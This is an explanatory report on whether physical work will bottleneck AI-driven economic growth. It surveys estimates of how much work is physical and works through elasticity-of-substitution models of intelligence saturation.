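# Physical bottlenecks on the economic impact of AI

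## The argument and the terms it uses

Physical bottlenecks are limits on economic growth that come from the need to move and change matter. They matter to forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) because AI so far mostly does information work, such as writing software or reading contracts, while people also need food, buildings, vehicles and nursing. In *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama describes serious discussion of growth rates of 10, 15 or 20 percent a year once machines outthink people, compared with the 2 to 3 percent that now counts as substantial. Sceptics answer that robots, factories and power stations multiply far more slowly than copies of a program. Their opponents think a capable enough AI would design better robots and factories, and build enough of them to end the shortage within years.

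A careful sceptic grants that AI is better than any human at everything a person could do from a desk, and that it costs next to nothing. Fukuyama grants the first of these for the sake of argument and still doubts that growth would explode, because even with a plan for a better mousetrap, somebody has to get the metal, cut it, find that the spring jams and change the design. Fukuyama thinks no intelligence will ever simulate materials well enough to make this trial and error unnecessary. Having the AI design robots and factories doesn't help at first, because today's people and machines must build the first ones.

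Fukuyama also writes that the planet lacks the land, water and energy for growth of that kind. That claim is about the economy's maximum size, whereas the bottleneck argument is about how fast the economy can grow and would hold even if the supply of copper were unlimited.

### Moving molecules in a kitchen

"Moving molecules" is shorthand for changing where matter is or what state it is in. The idea is much older than AI. John Stuart Mill argued in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that a worker can do nothing to matter except move it, after which "the properties of matter, the laws of nature, do the rest". For example, a farmer puts a seed in the ground, and the plant grows without further physical effort from the farmer. Bertrand Russell, in *In Praise of Idleness* (1932), divided work into "altering the position of matter at or near the earth's surface" and telling other people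 to do so.

Suppose a household renovates its kitchen in twelve weeks, with four weeks of planning and eight of work on site (the numbers are invented for illustration). The planning includes drawing the layout, comparing quotes, ordering the cabinets and scheduling the trades. The site work includes ripping out the old units, rerouting the pipes, plastering the wall and laying the tiles, as well as waiting for the plaster to dry and the tile adhesive to set. If AI made the planning instant and free, the renovation would still take eight weeks. An AI a thousand times cleverer than that would shorten it only slightly, if at all.

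A good planner also saves time on site, because the plumber doesn't turn up before the wall is open and nobody orders a sink that won't fit. An AI might propose plasterboard instead of wet plaster and save days of drying. So intelligence reduces the need for physical work, but each further improvement to the plan removes less waste. Mill's division also shows why extra workers or robots would only partly help. Two tilers can lay tiles faster than one, but the adhesive takes just as long to set.

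In this report, a *task* is a piece of work with its own result, such as fitting a tap. An occupation includes many tasks. A plumber, for example, also writes quotes and sends invoices. A *physical task* requires moving or changing matter, or being bodily present, at a particular place. The body doesn't have to be human, so a robot can do a physical task too. An *intelligence task* involves only handling information, so a person or program can do it from anywhere. In *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, the neuroscientist Konrad Körding and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu divide the whole economy in nearly the same way, into an intelligence sector and a physical sector.

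A *bottleneck* is an input or step whose limited supply or speed holds back the output of the whole. In the kitchen example, it is the work on site. Karthik Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) borrows a formula from computer architecture, Amdahl's law, to estimate the effect. If a fraction *f* of a job becomes *S* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*S*) times faster, which never exceeds 1/(1 − *f*), however large *S* gets. Planning takes a third of the kitchen's twelve weeks, so speeding it up can make the whole job at most 1.5 times faster. Duraisamy's acknowledged guess is that AI could address about 90 percent of what slows pure mathematics, which allows a tenfold speed-up, and perhaps 30 percent of what slows commercial aviation, which allows a speed-up of about 1.4 times. The formula treats *f* as fixed, but an AI that finds a new way to do the slow part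 changes *f*, and much of the disagreement is about how often that will happen.

### Three claims inside the argument

The argument joins three claims, and people often defend one of them as if it settled the others:

1. Much useful work is physical.
2. Physical work and intelligence work are complements.
3. Physical capacity grows slowly.

Two inputs are *complements* when having more of either one makes the other more valuable, so a shortage of one limits the value of both. Even a perfect kitchen plan is worth little without a fitter, and a fitter gets more done with a good plan. Mill said that asking which of two necessary inputs contributes more is like asking which half of a pair of scissors does more of the cutting.

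Even if much work is physical, the inputs may not be complements in this sense. People might accept virtual goods in place of material ones, putting off a new kitchen and spending the money on something AI makes cheaply. Then the economy, measured by what people value and pay for, could grow very fast even if kitchens stayed the same. Körding and Marinescu say their results depend on how readily intelligence outputs can replace physical ones, and that economists should measure this.

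Complementarity can hold even where very little work is physical, because a task can make up a tiny part of the payroll and still be essential. In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from "supplementary" work, which is not.

The physical share of the economy determines how much the economy can grow before the shortage limits it. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023), an essay in The Gradient by the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang, imagines an economy in which people write think-pieces and construct buildings, and AI speeds up only the writing. A hundredfold gain in writing productivity may only double the size of this economy. That happens if half the workers start in each trade and people want the two products in fixed proportion. Almost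 all the writers then become builders, and output of both products roughly doubles, but faster writing can raise it little further. If only a tenth of the workers had started in construction, the gain would be about ninefold. If writers cannot learn to build, the economy produces only extra think-pieces that nobody wants, so it gains nothing.

Even if both of these claims are true, the conclusion could be wrong if physical capacity can grow quickly. A reader's comment under the Körding and Marinescu article objects that intelligence could design robots, and ways of manufacturing them, that soon bootstrap to a very large influence on the physical world, and that the model seems to leave this out. The two researchers do give reasons to expect slow growth. For instance, manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months on average to complete, and their working paper, *(Artificial)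 Intelligence saturation and the future of work* (2025), assumes that AI scales at the speed of computer science while physical capital and labour do not. But the 25.6-month average is for factories that people design, finance and build, so it doesn't establish how long construction would take if machines did all of that work.

The *doubling time* is the time a growing quantity takes to double. At a continuous growth rate *g* it is 0.69 divided by *g*, so a stock of machines that grows at 10 percent a year doubles in about seven years. Over a decade that stock becomes 2.7 times as large, while something that doubles every six months, the pace Körding and Marinescu cite for AI's computing resources, becomes about a million times as large. If machines and computing are complements, most of the added computing is wasted because there are too few machines to use with it.

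*Full automation* is the condition in which machines can do every task that production needs, including physical tasks. A firm whose software plans kitchens flawlessly but whose human fitters install them is not fully automated. In growth theory, it matters whether machines can do all tasks or only most of them. Ramani and Wang illustrate this with a research process that has two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If machines write the summaries, a human must still pipette before the next paper can be produced. Restrepo analyses the opposite case, in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, the economy automates every bottleneck, and growth in computing power then drives growth in output. The two accounts are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about whether machines can take over the last essential task.

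### Human company and slow institutions

Discussions of physical bottlenecks often include two other obstacles, people's tastes and rules. The household may want to talk the design over with a person in a showroom, and the city may take three weeks to issue a permit. Both can delay the kitchen, but neither is a physical limit. A physical limit would remain even if tastes and rules changed overnight. The showroom visit and the permit would no longer be needed, but the plaster would take just as long to dry.

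Fukuyama gives a good example of the difference. An engineer at an AI company had suggested that advanced AI could bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that engineers already know what a good municipal water system looks like. The obstacles are residents who don't want higher bills, unionised workers who fear for their jobs, a finance minister with other priorities and, in some places, armed gangs that resell water. Laying the pipes would also take time, but these obstacles block the work before it reaches that stage.

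Human presence is harder to classify. Körding and Marinescu count a teacher in the classroom as part of the physical sector, citing the worse results of school districts that taught remotely during the COVID pandemic. Presence is a physical requirement of the task if pupils learn more when somebody is in the room, but if parents simply want that somebody to be human, it is a preference that no improvement in robots will remove. Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, notes that some workers who are generally needed in person, such as teachers and pharmacists, need little of the dexterity of a car mechanic or a surgeon.

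Separating physical obstacles from legal ones matters because only the legal ones can be removed by changing the law. A legislature can abolish a permit requirement quickly, and if one country keeps its requirements, another may go ahead without them. The time a material takes to dry is the same in every country. The two kinds of obstacle can also compound each other, as when a dispute over a power line's permit delays the factory that would have made the robots.

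### From Moravec to the end of 2026

The observation that perception and movement are harder for machines than reasoning goes back to the 1980s. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but could hardly acquire "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed it to evolution, arguing that the brain's sensory and motor regions have been refined over a billion years, whereas abstract thought is recent and only feels hard.

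Erdil argues that a skill's evolutionary age does not by itself make it hard to automate, because basic communication is an old skill and yet computers exchange information much faster than humans do. The skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival, so that selection kept improving it. Such skills vary little from person to person, so people mistakenly think they are easy. Research mathematics looks harder than picking up a cup because far fewer people can do it. In December 2024, Erdil expected AI to automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics before plumbing, car repair and surgery.

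The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines (tic-tac-toe) and many are hard for both (predicting stock prices), but researchers leave these out because they find them boring or hopeless, and the tasks that remain make the paradox look like a law. Recognising objects in images was a standard example of the paradox until performance improved sharply around 2012. Erdil's ordering has held up well for mathematics, but Narayanan's objection limits what can be concluded from it. The paradox may help explain why robots have lagged, but it is no basis for predicting how long they will continue to lag.

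The economic version came from Eli Dourado, in *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), who asked what would happen if AI changed everything except the economy. Dourado went through four large industries whose main troubles computers and the internet had not cured:

- In housing, the biggest driver of urban costs is land-use policy.
- In energy, anyone who wants to build a solar farm or a transmission line faces years of delay and lawsuits.
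- In transport, the US government had opposed cutting the crews of cargo trains by even one person.
- In health care, the cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly through what Dourado calls industry dysfunction.

Media, at perhaps 2 percent of world output, was the only industry Dourado was sure AI would disrupt. Nearly every obstacle in the essay is institutional, although people often cite it as a case for physical limits. The main exception is a remark that construction robots such as Boston Dynamics's Atlas need too much capital. Dourado also admits to a poor record as a forecaster, having watched an early online video at about one frame per second and concluded that the technology would never work. Dourado adds that it would have been right to predict that online video would do nothing for economic growth.

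Later the same year, Ramani and Wang gathered the technical, social and economic objections into one case. They thought growth was very unlikely to accelerate much without progress in manipulating the physical world, since housing, health care, manufacturing and transport all have a large physical component. Like Dourado, they mixed this argument with one about slow institutions, noting that London Underground drivers earn close to twice the national median although the technology to replace them, at least in part, has existed for decades. Much of what they wrote about the limits of software has aged badly, but their point about physical manipulation has held up better.

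On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Kai Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day. The general press also covered the news, including Euronews in *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026).

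The economist Noah Smith writes in the newsletter Noahpinion that few people expected AI to affect mathematicians' work before truck drivers', and that long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did a decade ago. Robots can already do about three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but according to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), they are cheaper than people for 0.3 percent of all job tasks. Smith doesn't conclude that this will last. Robots are capital, so a society can build more of them by reinvesting what it produces, and cheap batteries have made them easier to power.

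Earlier forecasts of household robots give some reason for caution. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who promised in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. They still think the evidence has begun to change, because general-purpose AI models not built for robots can now control them and have beaten specialised systems in some manipulation tests.

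## How much work is physical

Much useful work is physical, but whether *most* of it is depends on what one counts. For example, a small kitchen firm (the numbers are again invented) might employ a designer at $60 an hour and a fitter at $30, each for 40 hours a week. The designer works only at a desk, and the fitter spends 10 hours a week on quotes and invoices.

- By jobs, half the firm's work is physical, because one of the two employees has to be on site.
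- By hours, 37.5 percent is physical (30 hours out of 80).
- By wages, a third is physical if all of the fitter's pay counts, and a quarter if only the pay for hours on site counts.
- By tasks, the answer depends on how finely somebody has divided up the work. Listing "fit the sink" and "fit the tap" separately makes the firm look more physical, although the work is the same.
- By spending, almost everything is physical, since the customer is paying for a kitchen.

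### Jobs that people can do from home

*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), written early in the COVID pandemic, estimates how many Americans could work from home during a lockdown. It uses O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that includes surveys of workers in almost 1,000 occupations. Dingel and Neiman chose fifteen conditions, any one of which rules out working from home. For example, an occupation is ruled out if most of its workers are outdoors every day, if they spend most of their time walking or running, or if handling and moving objects is very important to the job.

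People can do 37 percent of US jobs entirely at home. These jobs pay better than average, so they account for 46 percent of wages. Work that people can't do entirely at home therefore accounts for most jobs (63 percent) and most wages (54 percent).

The word "entirely" matters because a single physical requirement disqualifies a whole occupation, including its desk work, so the 63 percent is not the amount of physical work in the economy. The method also errs in the other direction. Dingel and Neiman call their 37 percent an upper bound because their conditions cover what makes working from home impossible but miss much of what only makes it difficult. For example, the method classified all childcare workers as able to work from home, although both economists had judged this impossible when they went through the list by hand.

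The result is still fairly robust. Nearly all teachers were counted as able to work from home, and reclassifying them would lower the estimate by about six points, to 31 percent. Another 8.6 percent of jobs were ruled out only because they involve working directly with the public. Dropping that condition, perhaps because customers could make do with a video call, would raise the estimate to just under 46 percent. In both cases, more than half of jobs still require people to leave home.

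Whether people spend on goods or services is a poor guide to how much physical work they pay for. In the same data, jobs that people could do from home account for 36 percent of wages in manufacturing, because manufacturers also employ engineers, accountants and sales staff, and 7 percent in hotels and restaurants. A household that buys fewer appliances and eats out more is therefore shifting its spending from goods to services, but may well be paying for more physical work.

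### What happened in 2020

The lockdowns then showed how many people could work from home. For *Why Working from Home Will Stick* (2021), Barrero, Bloom and Davis ran a roughly monthly online survey of Americans aged 20 to 64 who had earned at least $20,000 in 2019. In May 2020, 40 percent of respondents were working from home, 26 percent were working on business premises, and just over a third were not working. Among people still working, home therefore accounted for more than 60 percent of paid days, up from about 5 percent before the pandemic.

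Körding and Marinescu, in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, cite the survey as evidence that 60 percent of workers could telework at the height of the pandemic, and infer that intelligence tasks plausibly make up a large share of all tasks. But the 60 percent leaves out everyone whose work had stopped, presumably in many cases because they couldn't do their jobs from home. The share of all respondents, 40 percent, is the better figure for this purpose. It is close to the 37 percent that Dingel and Neiman predicted from job descriptions, and to the 35 percent of respondents who worked entirely from home that month in a separate survey they cite.

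By July 2026, only about 26 percent of paid days were worked from home, according to *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Over the preceding year, 62 percent of full-time employees worked entirely on site, 26 percent split their week and 12 percent were fully remote. The amount of home working understates how much work people could do from anywhere, and it doesn't show that work has become more physical since 2020. Business leaders told the researchers that they want people in the office for culture, motivation and innovation, and somebody who writes reports in an office is still doing an intelligence task.

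The survey reaches people through computers and phones, so it may include too many who are comfortable with technology, especially among the least educated. Analysts at AEI, a Washington think tank, also object to charts that join the survey to older Census Bureau data, which make home working seem to jump from 4.7 percent in 2019 to 61.5 percent in May 2020. The Census Bureau had asked a different question, about how people got to work. This objection weakens the estimate of how much home working rose, but it matters less for the share of work that is physical, which depends on the level of home working.

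### Tasks and hours

Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, looked at tasks instead of jobs because automation usually takes over parts of a job before the whole. He defined remote work as work a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. He used the AI model GPT-4o to label every task in O*NET as remote or not, and checked a small random sample by hand. GPT-4o labelled about 34 percent of the tasks as remote.

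This result is quite far from the 37 percent for jobs, even though the two figures look similar. The five most important tasks were all remote in only about 13 percent of occupations, and the top three were all remote in only 18 percent. If over a third of jobs could truly be done from home, these shares should be much higher. Barnett's explanation is that the pandemic temporarily lowered people's standards for what counts as doing a job adequately from home. A doctor could see patients by video, for instance, but the care may have been worse.

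The lowest estimate of the physical share comes from counting hours. In Anthropic's robot study, physical tasks take up 46 percent of US working hours, as Choi Hyo-kyung (2026) reports for the Korean news site iNews24. The researchers took account of how long each task takes and how many people work in each occupation. (This 46 percent has nothing to do with the 46 percent of wages above, which goes to jobs that people *can* do from home.)

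| Share | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | US paid days worked away from home, July 2026 | Barrero and colleagues |
| 66% | O*NET tasks that are not remote | Epoch AI |
| 63% | US jobs that people can't do entirely at home | Dingel and Neiman |
| 54% | US wages paid for those jobs | Dingel and Neiman |
| 46% | US working hours spent on physical tasks | Anthropic |

Part of the gap between 66 and 46 percent comes from counting tasks in one case and hours in the other. Another part probably comes from how each source treats human presence. A lawyer speaking in court does hardly any manual work but has to be there, so Barnett's definition excludes the task from remote work. Anthropic describes highly interpersonal work separately from work that needs physical skills, so its 46 percent may leave such tasks out. If so, the share of hours under this report's definition, which includes bodily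 presence, is somewhat above 46 percent, and "about half" is a safer description than "most". These figures cover only paid work. Adding cooking, cleaning and childcare at home, which are mostly physical, would raise the share.

In Ramani and Wang's model economy of think-pieces and buildings, making desk work free could multiply output by at most one divided by the physical share of work, even if every desk worker retrained as a builder. That limit is about 2.2 times if the physical share is 46 percent and 1.5 times if it is 66 percent. The share should be measured in hours, because retraining moves people's time from the desk to the building site.

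### A nurse's shift

Many jobs combine physical and non-physical work. Suppose a hospital nurse spends the ten working hours in a shift as follows. The hours are illustrative and don't come from a time study.

| Task | Hours | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Reading charts and handover notes | 0.5 | Intelligence |
| Planning the order of the day's care | 0.5 | Intelligence |
| Phoning doctors, the pharmacy and relatives | 1 | Intelligence |
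| Writing up records | 2 | Intelligence |
| Explaining medicines to a patient who is going home | 0.5 | Depends |
| Measuring temperature and blood pressure | 1 | Physical |
| Changing dressings | 1 | Physical |
| Washing, turning and lifting patients | 1.5 | Physical |
| Giving medicines and setting up drips | 2 | Physical |

The physical share of nursing work depends on whether we count jobs, hours or tasks. The job counts as wholly physical because no one can do this shift from home. Physical work takes up 55 percent of the hours, or 60 percent if the nurse has to explain the medicines at the bedside. Five of the nine tasks, a majority, are physical if that explanation has to happen in person, but only four are if a video call would do.

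Published figures for health care diverge even more. In the group of occupations that includes nurses, doctors and pharmacists, Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 5 percent of jobs from home. Euronews' *How AI will reshape work* (2026) reports that language models could in theory help with 59.9 percent of healthcare practitioners' tasks. Both can be right, because the second figure is the kind of score that, as researchers at Anthropic explain in a study of the labour market, measures whether a language model could make a task at least twice as fast, with half marks if that would take additional software. A task can count even if the model couldn't do it alone or someone needs to be in the room.

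Dividing up the shift like this also hides how the tasks depend on each other. A nurse washing a patient may notice a sore, ask about it and change the plan for the afternoon. Writing the record is an intelligence task, but much of its content comes from being at the bedside. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* warns against treating a job as a checklist and crossing out the exposed items one by one. If software took over all four hours of intelligence tasks in the table, the nurse would probably save fewer than four hours, because somebody would still have to tell the software what happened.

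### Poorer countries

The American figures understate how physical work is in most of the world. Dingel and Neiman applied their classification to the mix of occupations in 85 other countries. More than 40 percent of jobs in Sweden and the United Kingdom could be done from home, compared with fewer than 25 percent in Mexico and Turkey. Countries with less than a third of US income per person may have only half the US share of such jobs. The main reason is the mix of jobs. Under the American classification, about 1 percent of farming jobs and almost no construction jobs can be done from home, so countries where more people work in farming and construction have a lower share.

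This method assumes that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere. A shop manager in Accra may do less on a computer and more on foot than one in Ohio, in which case the method overstates how many people in poor countries could work from home. Estimates by Saltiel (2020), which Dingel and Neiman discuss, suggest that it does. Saltiel used surveys of workers in ten developing economies and found that the share who could work from home ranged from 5 to 23 percent. For Ghana it was about 5 percent, compared with 14 percent by the American method, and for Laos it was 9 percent, compared with 21. The surveys covered only urban areas, where one would expect more desk work, so a larger number of farmers does not explain the lower results.

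Farming also shows why "from home" is a flawed stand-in for "not physical". A family that farms the land around its house works at home and could have carried on through a lockdown without meeting anyone. Other researchers who reclassified farm jobs for this reason got much higher home-working shares for some poor countries. Reclassifying them makes sense for a study of infection but would be a serious mistake in a study of AI, since harvesting cassava is hard physical work.

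### How the share can move

These percentages can change, for example when a digital service replaces a physical one. A film that used to come on a disc now comes over the internet, so nobody has to press a disc, drive it to a shop or put it on a shelf.

Schooling is the best-known case in which moving work online went badly. Dingel and Neiman classed 98 percent of American teachers as able to work from home, which they thought sensible because so many schools were teaching remotely at the time. Körding and Marinescu argue that teaching should count as physical, based on two later studies. Cortés-Albornoz and colleagues (2023) found that lockdowns harmed pupils' academic performance, and Jack and colleagues (2023) found that school districts with virtual learning did worse than those without it. The comparison between districts is more useful because every district went through the pandemic,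 so the pandemic alone can't explain the difference. Districts that stayed remote may still have differed in other ways, such as how badly the virus hit them.

Körding and Marinescu attribute the losses to students missing the physical presence, order and hands-on work that a classroom adds to the teaching materials. Teachers also had to improvise their online lessons within days, so the losses are better evidence about hurried video teaching than about what a well-designed AI tutor could achieve with years of preparation. They do show that people can sometimes do a job from home but do it worse, which measures of feasibility miss.

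Replacing in-person work with remote work went much better in call centres. Barrero and colleagues describe a randomised trial in China in which working from home raised call-centre workers' productivity by 13 percent. Nearly a third of the gain came from more calls per minute and the rest from fewer breaks. At the US Patent Office, letting staff work from anywhere raised productivity by 4 percent. But elite chess players performed worse when they competed from home during the pandemic, even though chess involves almost no physical work.

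Office work as a whole has also changed permanently. In a later revision of their paper, Barrero and colleagues report that home working had settled at about 25 percent of paid workdays as of 2025, 3.5 times its 2019 level. In their model, returning to the old arrangements would lower output per hour by 3.5 percent when commuting time is included in the hours. They estimate that forced experimentation during the pandemic explains over 90 percent of the increase in home working. Employers and workers had not known how well it could go, so the share rose abruptly once they had to try it.

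It is doubtful how far this carries over to other work. Answering a customer's call was an intelligence task even when it was done in an office, so working remotely removed only the commute. Teaching seven-year-olds is more physical, since somebody has to keep them safe and in their seats, and setting a broken bone is more physical still. The successes suggest that people had overestimated how much of their work had to be done in person, but they provide little evidence that software can replace physical work.

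Firms can also eliminate a physical task, without needing a robot to do it, by redesigning the workplace. If the nurse's patients wore sensors that transmitted their temperature and blood pressure, the nurse would save most of the hour spent measuring them each shift, although somebody would have to attach the sensors and replace faulty ones. Sometimes the task only moves to people who aren't paid for it. A supermarket with self-checkout employs fewer cashiers, so paid physical hours fall, but the customers scan the groceries themselves.

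An engineer's essay, *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, argues that spending can also shift. As people get richer, they spend more on things with a high value for their weight, such as semiconductors and medical devices. Few people would have a use for ten houses, but they would pay for better hospitals. The essay's main example is the MRI scanner, which often costs more than $1 million. It attributes much of that price to skilled labour, because the makers of the scanner's specialised parts spread their design and engineering work over few units. If AI made that labour almost free, scanners could become far cheaper without using more material. The engineer got the cost breakdown from an AI model and doesn't trust its exact figures, so the example doesn't establish how large the effect is.

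Weight is also a poor proxy for physical work. A night in hospital weighs nothing, but it requires nurses, cleaners and cooks to work day and night. If people spend their extra income on elaborate hospitals, they may buy more physical work even as they buy less matter.

The share can also fall because physical work has become more productive. Farming made up most of the economy in many pre-industrial societies and now accounts for 1 to 2 percent of output in the United States, as Epoch AI notes, even though people still need food just as much.

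AI may well raise the physical share of human work. In Körding and Marinescu's model, AI gets cheaper much faster than physical equipment, so machines take over intelligence tasks first and people move into physical jobs. The physical share of human working hours then rises well above today's 46 percent, even if the economy's need for physical output stays the same.

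## Why cheap intelligence runs into diminishing returns

In *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, Körding and Marinescu model an economy with a physical sector and an intelligence sector. The physical sector uses workers, machines and buildings to produce physical output, P, while the intelligence sector uses workers and AI systems to produce intelligence output, I. Workers can move freely between the sectors, but machines, buildings and AI systems cannot. The economy combines P and I into total output, Y, which people consume.

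Intelligence saturation is the shrinking gain from adding intelligence while physical inputs stay fixed. Körding's companion essay, *Intelligence saturation*, gives the example of a baseball batter who would miss some balls even with an infinitely clever brain, because an arm can only move so fast.

### The formula

Körding and Marinescu combine the two outputs with a standard formula from economics:

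Y = [aP^r + (1 − a)I^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

- P, I and Y are the physical, intelligence and total output just described.
- a is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of physical output. When P and I are equal, a is also the physical sector's share of income.
- s is the elasticity of substitution. If intelligence output becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to physical output, buyers use about s percent more of it relative to physical output.
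- r is s rewritten in the form the formula needs. It is negative when s is below 1 and positive when s is above 1.

(The paper uses τ, σ and ρ for a, s and r.) Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, because s stays the same however much P and I change.

Suppose a = 0.5 and P stays at 1. If s = 0.5, then r = −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/P + 0.5/I). At I = 1, Y is 1. Raising I to 10 gives 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.82, and raising it to 100 gives 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. More intelligence shrinks the second term in the denominator towards zero but leaves the first at 0.5, so Y never exceeds 2.

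If s = 2, then r = 0.5, and at I = 100 output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. Returns still diminish, since a hundredfold increase in intelligence raises output only about thirtyfold, but output has no upper limit.

Whenever s is below 1, the ceiling on Y is P × (1/a)^(s/(1 − s)). The exponent rises steeply as s approaches 1, as the last column shows for a = 0.5 and P = 1:

| s | Y at I = 10 | Y at I = 100 | Y at I = 1 million | Ceiling |
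|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 0.7 | 2.41 | 3.72 | 5.01 | 5.04 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | 250,500 | None |

A bounded gain can still be large. Physical and intelligence output are complements at both values of s, but the ceiling is a doubling at s = 0.5 and a 512-fold increase at s = 0.9. To get even halfway to the higher ceiling, the economy would need about seven billion times as much intelligence.

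Past experience is a poor guide here. As the first column of results shows, a tenfold increase in intelligence gives fairly similar results at s = 0.5 and s = 0.9. The two diverge only after much larger increases, which no economy has yet seen.

How far output can rise also depends on the weight a. Suppose AI takes over every intelligence task and then grows without limit, while all workers move into the physical sector and share the machines that exist today. With Körding and Marinescu's baseline values, s = 0.6 and a = 0.20, output levels off at nearly 20 times its level before automation. With a = 0.35, the highest weight they try, it levels off at about 8 times. They conclude that AI will bring a "significant but ultimately bounded transformation". But a twentyfold gain over twenty years would mean growth of about 16 percent a year, well inside the range that Fukuyama finds hard to believe.

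### Where the 0.6 comes from

Körding and Marinescu acknowledge that nobody has directly measured how easily intelligence output can replace physical output. They take their value from Oberfield and Raval (2021), who estimated how easily capital and labour replace each other in US manufacturing, and use 0.6 as the middle of the range. They reason that capital is more like a physical input and labour more like an intelligence input.

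This is a weak guide because a lot of factory labour is physical, as Dingel and Neiman's wage data for manufacturing showed, and factory capital includes computers and control software, which belong on the intelligence side. The borrowed number therefore describes a different pair of inputs, in a single industry. It also comes from a period when the balance between capital and labour changed modestly, whereas the model applies it to AI that doubles every few months. Körding and Marinescu also run the model with values from 0.5 to 0.9 to check how much the choice matters. In the worked example above, the ceiling is 2 at the low end of that range and 512 at the high end.

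They also offer indirect evidence, of varying quality, that the benefits of intelligence level off. Among the top 3 percent of earners, cognitive ability declines slightly as pay rises. Psychologist Lewis Terman's study of gifted children rejected two future Nobel laureates because their IQ scores were too low. But these findings compare people who differ fairly little in intelligence and compete for the same jobs and prizes. They don't show what would happen if a whole economy had far more intelligence.

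Computers improved exponentially, but information technology added at most about one percentage point to annual economic growth at its peak, in the 1990s and 2000s. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who notes that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

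That is consistent with saturation, but those computers could do only some intelligence tasks, so the ones left to people may have limited output as much as physical work did. The early chatbot studies that Körding and Marinescu cite have the same problem. Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time, and Americans interviewed in late 2024 reported time savings equal to 1.4 percent across the whole workforce. Those chatbots could do far less than the AI systems of late 2026, so the savings may have been small only because the tools were weak.

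### Estimates from the pandemic

Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, tried to estimate the elasticity between remote and on-site work from what happened in 2020. Roughly a third of American workers switched to remote work, yet output fell by only about 9 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, partly because millions of people stopped working altogether. Barnett argues that output should have fallen much more if the two kinds of work were strong complements. Fitting the formula to US data from 2008 onwards gives s = 12.9, a figure Barnett says to take "with a huge grain of salt".

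Barnett also considers stand-ins for the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work. One is the elasticity between skilled and unskilled labour. In a review of 682 published estimates, most were between 1 and 3, though the elasticity may be closer to 4 after correcting for publication bias. This stand-in is imperfect because some highly skilled workers, such as surgeons, can't work remotely. As a pessimistic case, Barnett uses 0.5, a value economists have used for substitution between food and other goods, on the grounds that other goods can't replace food for someone who is starving.

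Barnett then supposes that AI multiplies the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000 and that half the displaced workers move to on-site jobs. At s = 0.5 the US economy doubles, which would mean growth of over 7 percent a year if the doubling took a decade. At s = 10, which Barnett thinks more likely, the economy grows more than tenfold.

*Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the high estimate. The tasks that moved online in 2020 were the easiest to move, so they are weak evidence about the rest. Government stimulus also propped up output, which hid some of the loss from the switch.

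A more basic problem is that the shift to remote work did not replace physical tasks with intelligence tasks. An accountant working from home in April 2020 was doing the same intelligence task as in February. Barnett partly concedes this, writing that output may have held up because many tasks could be done remotely all along. If so, the pandemic is evidence about the size of the intelligence sector but provides little evidence about the elasticity.

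Even a correct estimate for 2020 might not hold after a thousandfold increase in remote work. The forum post illustrates this with an economy of accountants and bricklayers. Both trades need remote and on-site work, and neither can substitute one kind for the other, but customers switch easily between the two products. When remote work becomes cheap, customers buy more accountancy, so the economy as a whole looks very flexible, with a measured elasticity of about 10. But the on-site work that accountants need eventually runs short. If on-site work has a weight of 1 percent in accountancy, a thousandfold increase in remote work raises output about fiftyfold. If the weight is 25 percent, output stalls at about 2.3 times its starting level, even though this case assumes that customers switch more readily.

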